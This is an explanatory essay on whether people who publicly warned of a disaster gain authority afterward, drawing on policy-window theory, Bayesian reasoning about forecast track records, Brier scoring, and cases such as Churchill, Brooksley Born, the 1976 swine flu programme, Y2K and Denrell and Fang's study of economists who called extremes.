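# Whether public warnings made before a disaster confer authority after it

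## What it means to gain authority from a warning

After a disaster, the public often decides that the people who warned of it were right. Officials, employers and voters may then start to believe, consult or obey those people, or may do none of these things. It is not obvious that they should do any of them, since a person can be right about one disaster by luck, or by predicting disasters every year. Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied parts of the question.

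An on-record warning is a dated public statement, made before the event, that a particular kind of harm is likely or possible. Vindication is the public judgement, after the event, that the warning was right. A person has authority on a subject when others believe, consult or obey them about it, and someone who gave a warning can be vindicated without gaining authority.

People call both Winston Churchill and Brooksley Born vindicated for warnings they gave before a disaster. Churchill spent much of the 1930s warning Parliament about German rearmament. He returned to the cabinet on the day Britain declared war in September 1939 and became prime minister eight months later. Born, a US regulator, warned about derivatives a decade before the 2008 financial crisis. She received the Profile in Courage Award in 2009 but never held regulatory office again.

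### Four gains under one word

Honours are prizes, medals and honorary degrees. They are easy to give because a prize jury gives up no power by making an award, and it is usually not part of the institution that ignored the warning.

Attention includes interviews, readers, citations and invitations to testify. It is easy to count, but people can read too much into it. In a column for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a hopeful view, that competition for airtime weeds out pundits with poor records, and a sceptical one, that the mass media choose pundits who suit popular prejudice. If the sceptics are right, the more famous forecasters could be the less accurate ones.

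Office means a post with the power to make decisions. A seat on an official inquiry is a weak form of office, because members of an inquiry can question witnesses and recommend changes but cannot enact them. An inquiry may also come after major decisions have been made. The commission on the September 11 attacks began work more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004. By then, Congress had passed the USA Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers, and had created the Department of Homeland Security.

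The last gain is adoption, which means that a government or company does what the warner proposed. Attention does not guarantee adoption. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats as a separate puzzle why governments take up some policies for discussion but never adopt them. Adoption is also the hardest of the four gains to credit to a particular person, since several people have usually proposed much the same thing, and a minister can use a proposal without involving the person who made it.

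A gain on any of these measures means little unless we know where the warner started. American nuclear power was already in decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, which many people believe brought down the industry. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, cites earlier work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the civilian nuclear option was for practical purposes dead by 1974. The number of planned reactors had dropped a long way by the early 1980s, but anyone who measures that drop from 1979 will credit the accident with a decline that was already five years old. The same mistake is easy to make with careers. Churchill had been home secretary and chancellor of the exchequer long before he began warning about Germany, so he started much closer to power than most warners do.

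The warner's standing after the disaster should therefore be compared with their standing before it and with the fate of the people who dismissed the warning. If those people also rise, or simply keep their jobs, the disaster may have raised demand for everyone who works on the subject, right or wrong. Neville Chamberlain, whose appeasement policy Churchill had attacked for years, stayed in Churchill's war cabinet until illness ended his career in autumn 1940. Lord Halifax, another appeaser, remained foreign secretary until that December. The four measures and both comparisons apply to every case that follows, from the regulators of 2008 to the AI forecasters of 2026.

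### How a disaster opens the way to change

Officials have to ignore most problems most of the time. The best-known account of how a problem gets their attention comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working in US health and transport policy and published his theory in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes it. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems competing for officials' notice, ideas and worked-out solutions, and politics, including the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which someone can join all three. Policy entrepreneurs are the people who invest their time and money in joining them.

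Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone has used them, often because attention has shifted to another problem.

A disaster can open a policy window. Policy scholars call such a disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as examples. His definition is narrower than the everyday idea. A *potential* focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and elites at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until its effects appear, which in his work means over roughly the next two years.

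Before a disaster, the people who run a field can often keep a warning within it. Afterwards everyone learns at once that something went wrong, which matters for warners because insiders no longer control who joins the argument. Kingdon thought a disaster still needs to be accompanied by existing ideas and preferably by other disasters around the same time. His transport interviewees mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and two aircraft collided over San Diego.

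Birkland has concluded that his early account of what follows a disaster was at best incomplete. In that account, the event reveals causes, people learn from it, and policy improves, so whoever had named the cause in advance would be the obvious person to ask. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found many competing explanations, among them easy access to guns, violent video games, lax parenting and underfunded school programmes. The laws Congress then passed addressed little of this. They toughened criminal penalties for school shooters and paid for school security, both of which were within Congress's constitutional powers. Someone who in 1998 had correctly identified a cause that these laws didn't address might have gained no authority from it.

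*Crisis Exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) centres on how politicians and interest groups compete to define a crisis in its aftermath. Some call it an unlucky incident that requires no reform, some a threat to a sound system that needs defending, and some an opportunity to replace a rotten one. In the political contest, critics try to hold the people in office responsible, while those in office try to escape blame. At the same time, advocates of policy change face defenders of existing arrangements.

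Critics of nuclear safety could point to a real accident at Three Mile Island, but they still had to argue over whether it proved them right, because it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Representatives of the nuclear industry readily went to Congress and argued that the plant's layers of backup had worked as intended. Oil companies could not make a similar argument after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled its cargo in Alaska in 1989. Birkland found that their representatives appeared before Congress less often than before the spill and talked about oil spills in general, while environmental groups appeared more often and referred to the ship by name.

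### Routes from a warning to influence

If that is roughly how change happens, a past warning could help the person who gave it in four ways. The most obvious is credibility, because a layperson usually cannot check an expert's reasoning but can often check whether a prediction came true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) gives the example of a solar eclipse forecast for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. People living in 2000 could only guess whether the forecast was right, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Goldman thought that an outsider who sees someone repeatedly make correct predictions can reasonably infer that the person has special knowledge, and that track records may be the best evidence outsiders have.

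Goldman's argument depends on experts being right "repeatedly", on questions with so many possible answers that lucky guesses are unlikely. A single warning of a crash is only one prediction, and whether there will be a crash is not so hard to guess. Goldman also concedes that outsiders can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts they are judging. So a person may well gain credibility from a correct warning without anyone having checked their other predictions.

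Having a proposal ready is a different kind of asset. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that by the time officials' attention suddenly turns to a problem, it is too late to devise a solution that is both technically workable and politically acceptable, because that takes years or decades. Successful entrepreneurs therefore prepare the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Birkland treats the Patriot Act as a textbook case. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks, before any commission had investigated them, and the American right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The people who wanted those provisions did not need to have predicted the hijackings. Someone who gave a warning based on a good diagnosis but has no draft bill may be left out of the policy response.

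To gain authority, a person who warned of a disaster also needs allies in office who want that person's advice. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes a talk in which Christoph Meyer presented research he did with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto. They found that a warning's persuasiveness depends on the kind of conflict, the political setting, and relations between the source and the recipient. They studied whether officials listen before the event, but those relations probably still matter afterward. Cairney likewise describes policy entrepreneurs building trust in the messenger through coalitions and networks.

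Last, a warner can be useful in assigning blame. Officials who face a disaster will want to say that nobody could have foreseen it. A dated document showing that somebody did is awkward for them and helps their opponents, who can argue, in the pattern Birkland describes, that the harm would have been avoided or reduced had the government acted. This can quickly bring a warner a great deal of attention, but the opponents are interested in the old document. Once the argument about blame is over, they have no particular need for the warner's views on what to do next, and the officials they blamed have strong reason to exclude the warner.

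### What one might expect to find

One expectation is that people who warn of a disaster gain authority they can use afterward. Both Goldman's argument and common sense support this. Officials who have just lived through a catastrophe badly want to avoid the next one, and someone who foresaw the last one seems a good person to consult first. If so, warners should gain more authority than people of similar prior standing who dismissed the danger. The gain should include office and adopted proposals, last into later decisions on the same subject, and be larger for people with better overall records.

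A more sceptical view is that influence goes to insiders and allies whatever they predicted. Officials may have good reasons for this. The chance to change policy after a disaster is brief, officials under pressure turn to people they already know and trust, and running an agency takes skills that have little to do with forecasting. If this view is right, the warning hardly matters once we account for earlier standing. Insiders who were wrong would do about as well as insiders who were right, and outsiders who were right would remain outsiders.

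Warners may also receive praise but no power. An institution or a public can acknowledge its error by honouring them, without changing who is in charge. A warner's presence may constantly remind colleagues of their failure, and someone who once broke ranks in public might do it again. If this pattern holds, warners would receive more honours and attention after the disaster but be no more likely to hold office or have their proposals adopted.

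Famous examples are hard to argue from because a case like Churchill's fits the idea of earned credit and the insider view equally well. Cases where the two views predict different outcomes are more informative, such as an outsider who was right or a well-connected official who was wrong. The same person can also gain different things by different routes. Having a proposal ready may lead to its becoming law under another name, while being useful to people assigning blame may lead to a year of television interviews.

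### Warners whose disasters never came

All of this assumes that one has found the right people to study, but the obvious way of finding them produces a biased sample. Historians and journalists look for warners after a disaster by asking who saw it coming, and nobody does the same search for disasters that failed to happen. The sample therefore leaves out people who made similar warnings on similar evidence and were wrong. This should lower one's trust in any given warner, by an amount that depends on how many such people there were.

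The swine flu episode of 1976 is an example of the missing cases. On February 13, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne published an article in the *New York Times* predicting a possible influenza pandemic. The same day, as he recalled in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he learned that viruses from sick soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, provisionally identified as swine influenza, were on their way to his laboratory. The coincidence made his prediction look like foresight. Tests indicated that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, and it resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic.

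Unlike most people who issue warnings, Kilbourne and the officials who shared his concern then saw the government act on theirs. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes how the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, proposed vaccinating the entire population. President Gerald Ford accepted the plan at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the country's two most famous vaccine scientists, and Congress paid for it. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December. By then doctors were reporting what looked like an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among the vaccinated, and there was no sign of the virus spreading. The government stopped the programme. In February 1977 a new health secretary dismissed the CDC director.

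That director was David Sencer, who wrote the paper with J. Donald Millar, the head of the vaccination programme, so they were defending their own work. New administrations also replace agency heads for all sorts of reasons. But it is hard to dispute their point that, had the virus spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small apparent risk of nerve disease. Sencer would have made the same decision on the same evidence, and people would now be citing him as the official who listened. His advisers had in any case called a pandemic a possibility, and the fact that it did not happen does not show that they were wrong.

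People who doubt a false alarm early, meaning a warning of an event that does not happen in the stated time, are forgotten too. One member of the committee that advised the CDC in March 1976 thought the government should stockpile the swine flu vaccine and not give it to anyone yet, which looks rather good in retrospect. Sencer and Millar do not name the member. Successful prevention also makes it hard to tell who was right, because people who heed a warning in time may prevent the disaster that would have confirmed it.

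Selection also distorts the record of disasters that did happen. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda has become the standard example of a catastrophe that governments could have prevented had they listened to plentiful early warnings. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, checked the sources that scholars cite for this claim and found that most contained no actual warning, only indications, which are facts that look ominous once one knows the outcome. They suggest this is partly due to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more foreseeable than it was. An on-record warning therefore has to have a date and name a particular kind of harm. Later readers, including the writer, can too easily make a memo expressing unease, or a recollection of having been worried, seem more prescient than it was.

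## How much a correct warning should raise trust in the warner

When someone gives a dated warning of a particular harm and the harm then happens, the warner may have understood something that others missed, or may have been lucky. How much trust should rise depends mainly on how likely a person with no special understanding would have been to give the same warning.

### Bayes' rule and the value of being specific

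Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the warner has real insight into this kind of disaster, and the evidence is that the warner predicted the one that happened.

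In a hypothetical case, a warner initially has a 10% chance of having insight. Before a stock market crash, 60% of people with insight and 30% of people without it were warning of trouble in the markets. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the correct warning raises the odds that the warner has insight from 1:9 to 2:9. That is a chance of about 18%, so the warner still probably has no insight.

Now suppose that the warning named the type of loan that would fail and the year. Perhaps 15% of people with insight would say something that specific, and 1% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 15, the odds become 15:9, and the chance that the warner has insight rises to 62.5%. A correct warning should raise trust more when it is specific, because someone who was guessing could easily have named another loan or another year.

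A correct warning from someone who constantly predicts disaster should raise trust very little, because it shows little skill. If someone has forecast a crash every January for twenty years, a forecast was bound to be on record before the real crash, with or without insight. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a 10% probability that the forecaster has insight stays at 10%. Vague warnings have the same problem. The sixteenth-century astrologer Nostradamus wrote 942 obscure, undated verses, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*, so his admirers can find one to match almost any event.

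The answer also depends on the initial chance that the warner had insight. If it was 1%, the specific warning raises it to only 13%. Repeated successes can raise it much further because their likelihood ratios multiply. Five correct calls with a likelihood ratio of 2 each turn odds of 1:9 into 32:9, or 78%, which is why Goldman insisted on repeated success. The calls have to be about separate events, however, so ten interviews predicting the same crash count as roughly one call.

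### Someone is nearly always right

If 1,000 people without insight each have a 1% chance of naming the disaster, about ten will be right. If they guess independently, the chance that none is right is about one in 23,000. Reporters who look for people who predicted the disaster will therefore almost certainly find some, and finding them is no evidence that anybody had insight.

If 1,000 people without insight each have a 1% chance of naming a disaster in advance, on average ten will be right. If another 20 people have insight and each has a 15% chance, on average three of them will be right. Thirteen people can then say they predicted the disaster, but only three of them, or 23%, had insight. Bayes' rule gives the same figure from starting odds of 20 to 1,000. Someone who first hears of a forecaster because of a correct call should start from those odds, however impressive the forecaster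 is in interviews.

Judging forecasters only after disasters also rewards exaggeration. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a quantity that usually lies near zero. One forecaster made the best use of the available information. Another, the extremist, had the same information but always added 2.5, in effect predicting an extreme every time. Across all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang have found a similar pattern among real economic forecasters.

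Forecasters have a reason to overstate danger. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody evaluates a forecast of an extreme event unless the event occurs, in which case the forecaster benefits greatly. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, instead of by what happened, removes the bias that comes from judging forecasts only after disasters. For a warner, that means taking every time they gave a 70% chance of disaster and checking whether disaster followed about 70% of the time. A forecaster who passes this check at every level of probability is well calibrated.

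### Scoring a whole record

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how accurate a forecaster's probabilities have been. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gave an 80% chance of a crash scores 0.04 on that prediction if the crash comes and 0.64 if it doesn't.

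Take ten years with one crash, and two forecasters who never change their minds:

| | Says 90% every year | Says 10% every year |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each of the nine quiet years | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Score in the year of the crash | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average over the ten years | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The second forecaster did far better than the first over the decade, despite seeming complacent in the year of the crash, when the first seemed prescient.

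The score also removes the reward for exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance of a crash is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. If they say 60% to get attention, they can expect 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect a better score by stating anything other than their real belief.

A forecaster can get a low score without any insight. The second forecaster in the table knows only the base rate, meaning how often crashes happen, and gets 0.09 without studying the economy. A fair test compares people on the same questions, both with each other and with someone who just quotes the base rate. It also needs probabilities, because nobody can score a statement that there is "a serious risk" of a crash. Most famous warnings give no probability, though some AI forecasters now publish predictions that outsiders can check.

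### When a false alarm should count against the warner

How much trust a warner should lose over a false alarm depends on the probability they gave. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses the fear that Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine more powerful arms. The United States sent several new types of weapon, and Putin did not use a nuclear weapon. Some commentators concluded that the worriers had been wrong each time and that it was safe to go further.

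Alexander compares a theory that each new weapon brings a 2% chance of a nuclear response with a theory that it brings no chance. Suppose we start by thinking the theories equally likely. The probability that three escalations pass without a nuclear response is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, on the first theory and 100% on the second. Three harmless escalations therefore move the odds from 1:1 to 0.94:1, which lowers the probability of the first theory only slightly, from 50% to about 48.5%.

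Alexander also imagines Penny Panic, a woman who announces before each election that a Republican victory will bring dictatorship. Suppose she puts the chance at 90%, and a listener who had thought it negligible decides that the two of them are equally likely to be right. The listener's estimate starts at 45% and should fall to about 0.09% after three elections without a dictatorship.

By the same arithmetic, 35 quiet escalations would lower the probability of the 2% theory to about one in three, and 109 would lower it to 10%. It therefore takes dozens of failed cautious warnings to discredit a warner, but only two or three confident ones.

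A cautious warning that comes true can still justify much more trust in the warner. If a warner put the chance of some disaster at 2% a year when conventional opinion put it at 0.1%, the disaster favours the warner's estimate by 20 to 1. An accurate assessment also counts the quiet years before the disaster, which favour the conventional estimate. Fifty of them would reduce the ratio to about 7.7 to 1, which is still a large gain for the warner.

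Failed warnings also count for less against the warner when the risk is rising. Alexander describes a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so surviving the smaller doses was poor evidence that the next one was safe. Penny can't use this defence, because nothing makes dictatorship more likely with each election. Alexander thinks that AI is like the drug, and that harmless earlier models don't discredit people who worry about more capable ones.

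This seems right, but it is generous to warners. Each time, the doctor said only that nobody knew whether the dose was safe, which was true. The patient's death shows that the doctor was prudent, but not that the doctor knew what dose would be lethal. To be trusted on that, a warner has to say in advance at what point the risk becomes large.

### Why it matters that the warning came first

After a disaster, many people can explain it, and some of their explanations fit the facts as well as the warner's. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for being fitted to one already known, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John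 Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

In an essay in *Cambridge Contributions*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (1998) illustrated Whewell's side with a story about his two sons. Jacob shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bullseye. Jonah shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. Jacob obviously deserves more credit, but Lipton denies that this settles anything about theories. The story is about the archer's skill, and a theory has the same content whenever someone thinks of it. Though the argument fails for theories, it works quite well for warners, because their skill is what we want to judge.

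Patrick Maher imagined two people who both say that the next coin toss will be heads. One has watched the previous 99 tosses and can recite the results, while the other correctly predicted all 99 beforehand. Almost anyone would trust the second person more. Maher used Bayes' rule to prove that this is reasonable, because 99 lucky guesses are so improbable that the person almost certainly has a reliable method. Correctly predicting one crash is closer to calling a few tosses, which is weaker evidence of such a method.

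There is also a case for giving the warner's explanation more weight. Lipton suggests that people who already know the facts tend to fudge their explanations, perhaps unconsciously, by adding complications until everything fits. People making a prediction don't know which complications would help, so they have no motive to add any. He compares them to doctors in a double-blind drug trial, who judge more reliably because they don't know which patients received the drug.

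Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave this worry a statistical form in 2004. Data contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can match the errors as well as the real pattern. A theory that does this is overfitted, so it fits the old data closely but predicts new data poorly. A scientist who builds a theory from half the data and correctly predicts the rest has probably avoided overfitting, but if she had all the data from the start, an outsider can't tell whether she did. Explanations of disasters seem especially prone to overfitting because there is usually only one disaster to explain and many unusual things about it.

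Hitchcock and Sober do not think that prediction always counts for more. If two scientists arrive at the same theory, it makes no difference that one predicted the data and the other fitted the theory to data already known. Prediction also makes no difference when outsiders can examine both scientists' theories and measure directly how simple they are and how well they fit. So the date of a warning is most useful to people who cannot assess the reasoning behind it. An engineer who can follow an analysis of a bridge's flaws has much less need to know whether its author wrote it before the bridge collapsed.

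Easy predictions should also raise trust less. Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 coin tosses alternate between tails and heads. Someone who predicted them in advance is then hardly more trustworthy about the hundredth toss than someone who only watched, because anyone watching can see the pattern. False theories also sometimes predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did even though it put the earth at the centre of the universe.

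None of this helps someone who merely remembers predicting the disaster. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, quotes a comparison between lying about whether one predicted a result and fabricating experimental data. An honest mistake of memory has the same effect on the evidence as a lie.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A correct warning can look wrong because people acted on it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), observes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. People warned in the 1980s that damage to the ozone layer would cause skin cancers, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to reduce the chemicals responsible. A critic of Tabarrok's work later cited those warnings as an example of exaggeration.

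When people take thorough precautions and no disaster follows, the outcome is weak evidence for or against the warning. Nothing would happen if the danger was imaginary, or if it was real and the precautions worked, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and trust in the warner should stay about where it was. Stronger evidence has to come from places where people ignored the warning.

The Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem is the standard disputed example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that power, banking and air travel would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Repairs cost an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong when the date changed.

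The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in print in 1999 that the Y2K problem was exaggerated. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence was that countries and small businesses that had done little were also fine. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country had serious trouble. The consulting firm Gartner had expected 35% of failures to come during 1999, as computers began to process later dates, but there were no reports that year of critical systems failing. Quiggin thought that organizations should have repaired most systems only when they failed.

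Martyn Thomas, who led the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, was defending his own work when he defended the repairs, but some facts support him. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a Swedish nuclear plant that set its clocks forward as a test in 1998, which caused the computers to shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the bug would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. By an estimate Thomas cites, Italy spent less per telephone line than the United States ($97 against $195), but still spent $2.5 billion in 1999.

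Late starters also had an easier job. Thomas reports that automated tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few pennies, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software patches issued worldwide protected people who had not prepared. Quiggin had already replied to this argument by asking why Australia needed to check its own devices one by one if fixes made elsewhere could protect Italy. That is a good question for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the first tools.

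Neither man has the comparison he needs, a set of similar countries that received no repairs from anyone. Still, the bug was real and would have stopped important systems. The predicted chain of collapsing systems did not occur even where preparations were thin, and Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the threat. It is still unclear whether the repairs were worth the money, partly because governments hardly tried to find out. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not try to weigh costs against benefits.

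Staff fixed many of the failures that did occur by restarting a machine or correcting a date, which fits Quiggin's policy of waiting for a system to fail. But that policy works only if somebody notices the failure, and one failure went unnoticed at first. From January 2000, a laboratory computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong test results. Some were told that they needed no further tests when they had a high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

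When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, Tabarrok expects the warner to lose credit, but Quiggin sees the opposite incentive. He points out that managers who ordered full Y2K repairs could always attribute the lack of failures to the repairs, while anyone who had advised waiting would take the blame for a failure. Both may be right, since the public can forget a warner whose employer is grateful. In *Y2K*, an essay for the twenty-fifth anniversary, Quiggin writes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that sceptics like him got "vindication, but no credit".

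### Being right about the danger and right about the remedy

Quiggin never denied that the bug existed, and he agreed that a few critical systems needed repair in advance. He and the repairers disagreed mostly about the remedy. So did the advisers on swine flu in 1976, when one wanted to stockpile the vaccine and others wanted to give it to everyone. Seeing a danger takes knowledge of how something can fail, but choosing a remedy also takes knowledge of what the alternatives cost and what harm they might do. A person may easily see the danger without knowing enough to choose the remedy. If a specific warning has raised the chance that a warner has insight to 62.5%, and half the people with such insight also know what to do, the chance that this warner has both is about 31%.

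A disaster may add surprisingly little to the case for drastic measures. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander imagines someone evenly divided between two theories, one putting the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic in a given decade at 33% and the other at 10%. A pandemic then proves to have come from a laboratory. The odds shift to about three to one in favour of the first theory, but the person's estimate for the next decade rises only from about 21% to 27.5%. Anyone who would ban the research at 27.5% should probably have wanted to ban it at 21%. He thinks the United States overreacted after the September 11 attacks to a danger that had been real all along.

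Alexander grants that a dramatic event helps people act together, because everyone who already wanted a change can see that others will now support it. Warners therefore have a good reason to campaign after a disaster, though this is no reason for anyone else to think better of their proposals.

A warner can publicly propose a remedy as well as predict a danger. Econlib's *Unconditional prediction is overrated* argues that people admire correct forecasts of recessions too much, and expresses more respect for someone who said that the economy in 2008 was uncertain but would depend on monetary policy. In a conditional forecast like this, the warner states what should happen if officials take a certain step and what should happen if they don't. Officials will do only one of the two, so a single case can't test the whole forecast, but several cases or countries can show whether the warner understands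 the remedy.

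## How people judge forecasters who called a rare event

Bayes' rule shows how much a correct warning should raise trust in the person who gave it. Researchers have studied how much it actually does, using experiments and the records of professional forecasters. Much of this research suggests that people give forecasters too much credit for correctly predicting a rare event, although they may also give too little after a disaster.

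### Economists who called the extremes

In the early 2000s the *Wall Street Journal* asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation, unemployment and growth. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used seven consecutive surveys, from July 2002 to July 2005, to check whether the economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes were also accurate in their other forecasts. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, according to Keohane's *Boston Globe* article *That guy who called the big one?* (2011).

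Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to have larger average forecast errors. The correlation was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the analyst who correctly called the largest number of unusual events (six) was the least accurate of all. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

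Sung Won Sohn, who ran a financial company in California, ranked first in the survey for 2005. After visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, he decided that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation while other economists were lowering theirs. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, which gave results consistent with the survey. People whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* quotes Denrell as saying that the wild predictions in the laboratory came from people with a taste for risk and nonconformity. He thinks the traits that lead to someone's famous correct prediction usually lead to their wrong ones too.

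### Why the hits came from poor forecasters

Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who takes all the available information into account seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* argues that people who go by intuition overreact to striking news and so predict extremes much more often. Some of those predictions are bound to come true.

The effect can be very large, as a made-up case shows. Suppose that forecasters have to predict a quantity that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that any value above 2 is extreme. That happens about 2.3% of the time. Before each outcome they see a signal, which is the true value plus a random error that varies as much as the value itself. Half of the variation in the signal is therefore error, and the best prediction is half the signal. A careful forecaster predicts exactly that, while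 an intuitive forecaster takes the signal at face value. A well-informed forecaster has a better source, with a tenth as much error variance, and also weighs it correctly. Over 10,000 outcomes, about 228 of them extreme, they would do roughly as follows:

| | Average squared error | Extreme values predicted | Predictions of extremes that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 23 | 14 |
| Intuitive | 1.00 | 786 | 145 |
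| Well-informed | 0.09 | 180 | 142 |

If careful and intuitive forecasters are equally common and nobody is well informed, about ten of every eleven people who predicted a given extreme outcome are intuitive forecasters, whose average squared error is twice that of careful forecasters. A reporter looking for people who predicted the outcome will therefore mostly find the less accurate group.

The intuitive forecaster catches 145 disasters and the careful one catches 14, but both have the same information. Anyone who wants earlier alarms and doesn't mind false ones can take precautions whenever the careful forecaster predicts a value above 1. They will then get exactly the same alarms at the same times, without the misleading, exaggerated predictions.

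Well-informed forecasters call almost as many extremes as intuitive ones, so counting hits doesn't distinguish them. But the well-informed forecaster gives 38 false alarms, while the intuitive one gives 641. Denrell and Fang's finding therefore depends on who is in the sample. Economists who read the same published statistics probably differ more in temperament than in knowledge, so most of the bold ones will be overreacting. In a group where a few people had much better information, those who made bold, correct forecasts could be the best forecasters.

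The investment blog Daily Speculations, which reports the correlation of 0.53, objects that the study covers only three years and that the economists' data were already old. It also objects that the measure builds in the result, since anyone who often predicts values far from the average will have large errors. The objection about the short period is fair. Seven surveys contain few extreme outcomes, and several of those may have reflected the same turn in the economy. If so, the analyst's six hits are weaker evidence than six independent hits would be.

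The complaint about built-in bias is also correct, but it weakens Denrell and Fang's argument less than the blog supposes. Their main point is that forecasters who often make bold predictions have both more famous hits and more errors, and that people who admire the hits don't notice they are using a biased measure. The correlation cannot show whether, among equally bold economists, those whose bold calls came true were any better than those whose calls failed. Denrell therefore claims more than his data support when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all".

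### From economic surveys to single disasters

A person who warns that a bridge will fall or a bank will fail chooses to speak, unlike an economist who fills in a form twice a year and has to give a number whether or not there is anything interesting to say. Such a person often speaks only once, and often because of something that colleagues have not seen or have not taken seriously. An engineer who has tested a part and found it cracking is much more like the well-informed forecaster in the table than the intuitive one.

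Ordinary accuracy is also a poor way to judge such a person. Someone may be hopeless at predicting next quarter's inflation and still understand exactly how a certain type of loan will go bad. A good record in calm times reveals little about who would foresee a sudden change, because in many fields the safest way to build one is to predict that nothing will change. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told the podcast Freakonomics that a forecaster who said every year that Hosni Mubarak would still be president of Egypt would have done extremely well until the year Mubarak fell.

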